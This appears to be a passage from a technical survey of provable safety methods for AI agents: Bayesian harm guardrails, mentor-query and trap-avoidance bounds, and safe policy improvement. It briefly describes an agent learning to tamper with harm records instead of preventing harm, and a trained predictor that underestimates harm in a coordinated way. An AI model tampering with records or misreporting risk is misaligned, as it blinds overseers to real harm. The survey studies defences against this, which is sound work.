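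Theories that have agreed so far can also be useful. An agent might learn to prevent harm from being recorded instead of preventing the harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the data can't favour either. With a small enough α, both are probably in the top set. If the theory about when harm occurs counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

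### Bandits that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simple game. On each of up to 25 steps, an agent picks one of ten options. Each option has ten known features, which are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories of what the list is, with equal prior weights. The reward is the number of counted features that the option has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so the options with the highest expected reward are also the most dangerous.

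The experiment compared four guardrails, with 10,000 games at each setting. One used the theorem for independent data, and another used the theorem for dependent data. The third used the average probability of harm over all the theories, and the fourth used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know. Each guardrail blocked any option whose estimated risk was above a cut-off, and the game ended safely if it blocked all ten options.

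The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions with a strict cut-off but many with a cut-off of 10 percent, even though its risk estimates were always correct. An agent that took a 10 percent risk on every step would set off an explosion in 93 percent of full-length games. To keep that figure below 5 percent, the cut-off would have to be about 0.2 percent per step.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better on both measures and sometimes worse on both. The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative as the one for dependent data was at a low α, although the game violates its assumptions.

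The theorem gives a guarantee here only if α is below 1/1,024, and a guarantee with 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.00005. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for fairly safe options. When an option had a 50 percent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

### Where the guardrail's guarantee ends

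A game with 1,024 theories is small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. Even finding the most cautious theory in the top set would be a hard search for a power network or the open-ended tasks people give AI agents, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do it. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in an approximate guardrail.

A 2026 post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the more basic limit is realizability, the assumption that one of the theories describes the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. Developers would have to verify this assumption to know that the bound applies. The post calls this requirement circular, because developers who could meet it would already have solved most of the safety problem. It also objects that the proofs need a countable list of theories and a well-defined harm variable. LessWrong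 automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, so the post has had little scrutiny, but readers can check its claims against the paper.

The point about countable lists matters least, since all computer programs form a countable set. The point about realizability is mostly right. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the assumption as a sufficiently broad prior. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior can still settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be closest overall because it predicts ordinary power flows very well, and still leave out the overheating that causes blackouts.

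As with an ensemble of imitators, the guarantee holds if, for each action, some theory in the top set doesn't underestimate the harm. The post therefore goes too far in claiming that the whole world-model must be checked. But a theory that is right about harm and wrong about other things will lose weight as data come in, and nothing in the proof keeps it in the top set.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a trained network to approximate the Bayesian posterior on which their guardrail relies. Training might produce a dangerous network, meaning one that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. To bound the probability of this, they group the possible networks by training loss. The probability is then at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the largest factor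 by which training can multiply this share.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either number, but it argues that R is small because a serious disaster would require many matching errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its predictions on the world.

The result limits harm only as estimated by the Bayesian posterior, not actual harm. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a network that reproduces the posterior perfectly will miss it. The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, queries designed to fool the network, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

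## Mentor queries with finite-time guarantees

Cohen and Hutter showed that their pessimistic agent matches its mentor in the limit. By assuming more about the task or the mentor, other researchers have bounded both an agent's losses and the number of questions it asks its mentor within a stated time.

### Traps

When mistakes are permanent, guaranteeing that an agent does well requires some extra assumption. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The second world swaps the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may put it in the zero-reward state permanently. If it picks that action at random, this happens half the time.

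Kosoy calls the zero-reward state a trap. Once an agent enters a trap, its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows in proportion to time.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning don't cover traps, which are states the agent can't recover from. Some theorems assume that the agent can recover from any state, or that the task restarts at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has permanently wrecked a power network can still meet this standard if it acts optimally from then on. Kosoy points out that learners designed to meet it in general environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

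### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor, her word for a mentor, and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. A sane advisor can still be mediocre. If none of five actions can do lasting damage, an advisor who picks among them at random is sane for any ε below 0.2. The regret bound compares the agent with the best policy, so always delegating isn't enough.

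The agent starts with N equally likely candidates, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then does the following:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a candidate at random according to the posterior weights and adopts the best policy for that candidate.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining candidate gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent acts. If not, it delegates.
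3. After each step, it updates the weights and drops any candidate whose weight is below a threshold η.

As long as the agent keeps the true candidate, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, so it never enters a trap. The probability that it drops the true candidate, averaged over the candidates, is at most η(N − 1).

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when candidates with substantial weight disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice helps tell them apart. With ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees that each delegation yields at least 0.038η nats of information on average, and the agent starts with only ln N nats of uncertainty. If N is 1,000 and η is one in 100,000, the agent has about a 1 percent chance of dropping the true candidate. Otherwise, it delegates at most about 18 million times on average,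 however long it runs.

For a planning horizon of H steps, the best settings make the average regret shrink as H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grow as H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the regret bound by a factor of 10 and allows 10 times as many delegations. If the list gets longer, keeping the same regret bound requires the horizon to grow faster than the sixth power of the list's length N, so doubling the list requires a horizon more than 64 times as long.

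The sanity condition is also strict, since an engineer who permanently wrecks the network with one plan in a billion doesn't meet it. Kosoy has suggested dropping the condition by combining delegation with her quantilal control, which caps the time an agent spends in each state relative to a trusted policy. The trusted policy would be the advisor's behaviour, which the agent would learn while running. The regret bound would then compare the agent with the best guaranteed value under quantilization and include a term proportional to the advisor's own rate of falling into traps. Kosoy presented this as future work and didn't prove the bound.

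### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a list of possible worlds. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor with a fixed policy. The paper defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

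Small risks compound when the survival probabilities of each step are multiplied together. An agent that survives each step with probability 99.9 percent has a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Here, the total regret has to go to zero as the planned number of steps, T, increases, whereas ordinary online learning requires only that the average loss per step go to zero.

The agent never observes the survival probabilities and learns only what the mentor would do. Its behaviour therefore does not depend on what the catastrophe is, and the guarantee covers any catastrophe that fits the assumptions, even if nobody has described it.

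Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of time steps on which an agent queries its mentor goes to zero, there are problems where the mentor always survives and the agent almost never does. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help the agent tell them apart in the others.

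For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and the risky action's chance of catastrophe averages one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 80,000.

### When the mentor's answers carry over

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Their assumption, called local generalization, is that for some number L and any two situations x and x′,

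|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor approved an outage when a line carried 60 percent of its capacity, approving one at 61 percent can't be much more dangerous than doing what the mentor would do at 61 percent. The agent has to measure distances between situations, but it doesn't have to know L.

The impossible problems satisfy this assumption too, because their risks change gradually. Plaut and colleagues therefore also limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. They assume the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. For yes-or-no decisions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies "approve the outage if the load is below some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. Some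 threshold gives either answer for any single load, but no threshold approves the higher of two loads and rejects the lower. In the impossible problems, a policy's answers in one section don't restrict its answers in the others, so the VC dimension has no limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. This condition caps the density ratio for the environment rather than the agent, and it stops an adversary from always choosing loads right next to the unknown threshold. The theorem also allows arbitrary situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best learner to make. That number is infinite for thresholds between 0 and 1.

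### How the agent decides when to ask

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a later version of the algorithm. It works with a finite set of policies that approximates the mentor's class, and it gives each of them a weight. At each step:

1. The policies vote, and the agent draws a proposed action at random according to their weights.
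2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar situations for the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action. If that is more than a distance r away, or there isn't one, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the situation to the record.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. With probability k/T, whether or not the situation is familiar, it also checks what the mentor would do and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees.

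The random checks limit the number of wrong proposals, and the distance rule limits the harm from each. If the agent acts on a wrong proposal, the mentor must have taken the same action in a situation at most r away, so the probability of survival is at most Lr lower than it would be with the mentor's action. With M wrong proposals, the total added risk is at most LrM.

Suppose a situation has a single feature, a load between 0 and 1, and L, σ and the VC dimension are all 1. The table also uses 1 for the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

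| Steps | Distance r | Questions | Share of steps | Wrong proposals | Limit on added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 34,000 | 3.4% | 360 | 36% |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 5.7 million | 0.57% | 2,900 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1.0 billion | 0.10% | 22,000 | 2% |

The added risk covers the whole run, on top of the mentor's own risk. A quantilizer's bound instead multiplies the engineers' rate of harm, so it becomes stricter if they are safer. Here, if the engineers have a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the network over the whole run, the agent could still have about a 2 percent chance after a trillion steps.

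With n features, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one feature, these are T^(3/4) and T^(−1/4). The 2024 algorithm's risk bound shrinks faster, as T^(−1/3), but its bound on questions also grows faster, as T^(5/6). More features make both rates much worse, because halving r can multiply the number of unfamiliar regions by 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with ten features may ask on 53 percent of the first million steps and 39 percent of the first billion.

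### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward in a world where their actions affect later situations. It measures regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would avoid, its regret includes everything the mentor would have earned afterwards.

Plaut and colleagues show that the same algorithm works here unchanged. Its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the earlier bound holds for any definition, including "the network enters one of these states". Applying the bound to every set of states shows that at each step the agent and the mentor have nearly the same probability of being in any given set. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this small difference in probability can reduce the reward per step only slightly. The total regret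 grows at the same rate as the number of questions, so the per-step averages of both go to zero even if the number of states is infinite.

The agent doesn't use the rewards either, so the company can define the reward as 1 − C for any hidden cost C between 0 and 1. The theorem then limits how much more hidden cost the agent causes than the mentor does. With one feature, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess over a million steps is at most about 32,000, or 3.2 percent of the maximum.

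Unlike Kosoy's agent, Plaut and colleagues' agent is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor. They also acknowledge that it needs to measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Sometimes no mentor is available, and the only data are records of an existing policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses that policy, called the baseline, as the fallback. The method counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated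 value among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose the engineers respond to an overloaded line in one of three ways, with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent, and only the third has too few records. The new policy keeps the third response at 5 percent and gives the other 95 percent to whichever of the first two looks better.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

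ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement).

Here N is the threshold, S the number of states, A the number of actions, V the largest possible return, and γ the discount factor applied to rewards at each step. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5 percent, reducing the first term to a tenth of V requires a threshold of about 33 million records for each action in each state. Few actions would meet that threshold, so the new policy would hardly differ from the baseline.

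Laroche and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, using 100,000 random datasets per comparison. It did better than competing algorithms on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. A variant that may take poorly tested actions less often than the baseline, but not more often, was even safer in these tests, although it has no guarantee.

This theorem bounds the loss of measured return but not hidden cost. If the reward records only savings, the method can move nearly all the probability to a well-tested action that the engineers take 1 percent of the time, making it almost 100 times as likely. Any blackouts the action causes don't count against the new policy. The company could include blackouts in the reward, but then it would have to describe the harm after all.

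Two follow-ups relax the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on policy changes that tightens as uncertainty grows, which makes the method less conservative. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee relative to the true baseline even when the learner must estimate that baseline from the records.

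### Recent work with and without a mentor

The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen, whose prior allows for very negative rewards, also has finite-time bounds. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). To learn from its mentors, the agent begins a handover at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. If γ is 0.99, a mentor is in charge about 70 percent of the time around step one million and about 26 percent around step one billion.

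The constants are very large. Suppose the agent has one mentor, the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the lowest reward in the prior is −999. The agent then defers for safety at most about 69 million times on average, but the theorem guarantees a typical shortfall below 0.1 only after about 2 × 10³⁴ steps.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always earns zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. The agent experiments only within about ln T of that situation, which limits the loss from a single mistake, and stops acting in any small region where the evidence shows that acting does harm.

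Over a million steps with L = 1, the agent can lose at most about 14 on any one action. For situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no agent can guarantee this if every situation is too far from the familiar one, because the agent then has no safe way to experiment. Their agent needs to know L, and it causes some harm in learning which actions are harmful.

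*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that SOOPER, an algorithm that learns over repeated episodes, satisfies its safety constraint throughout learning and that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires designers to state the constraint in advance.

### Similarity in place of a prior

Kosoy's theorem and the Golden Handcuffs bounds still require the true world to be in the agent's prior. A smaller prior weight on the true world means more delegations, a longer horizon or a larger constant. Plaut and colleagues need no model of the world or probabilities for different worlds, but they still need a form of realizability, because the mentor's policy has to be in the known class.

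Local generalization also rules out the "twins" that cause trouble for Bayesian learners, which are hypotheses that match the truth until some new event and then diverge. If the event leaves the situation close to a recorded one, the assumption implies that the mentor's earlier answer is still nearly as safe as the right one. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The bounds depend on the number of features instead of a prior weight.

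The assumption can fail where danger changes abruptly. Suppose a protective relay trips when a line reaches 100 percent of its capacity. Loads of 99.9 and 100.1 percent are numerically close, but an outage that is safe at the first could black out a city at the second. Plaut and colleagues respond to a similar medical example by arguing that a better encoding would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need that encoding, but its measure of distance has to reflect it, including any undiscovered thresholds. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include the relay could allow for the threshold before the first accident, while an agent that measures distance by load alone could treat 100.1 percent as familiar and approve the outage without asking the mentor.
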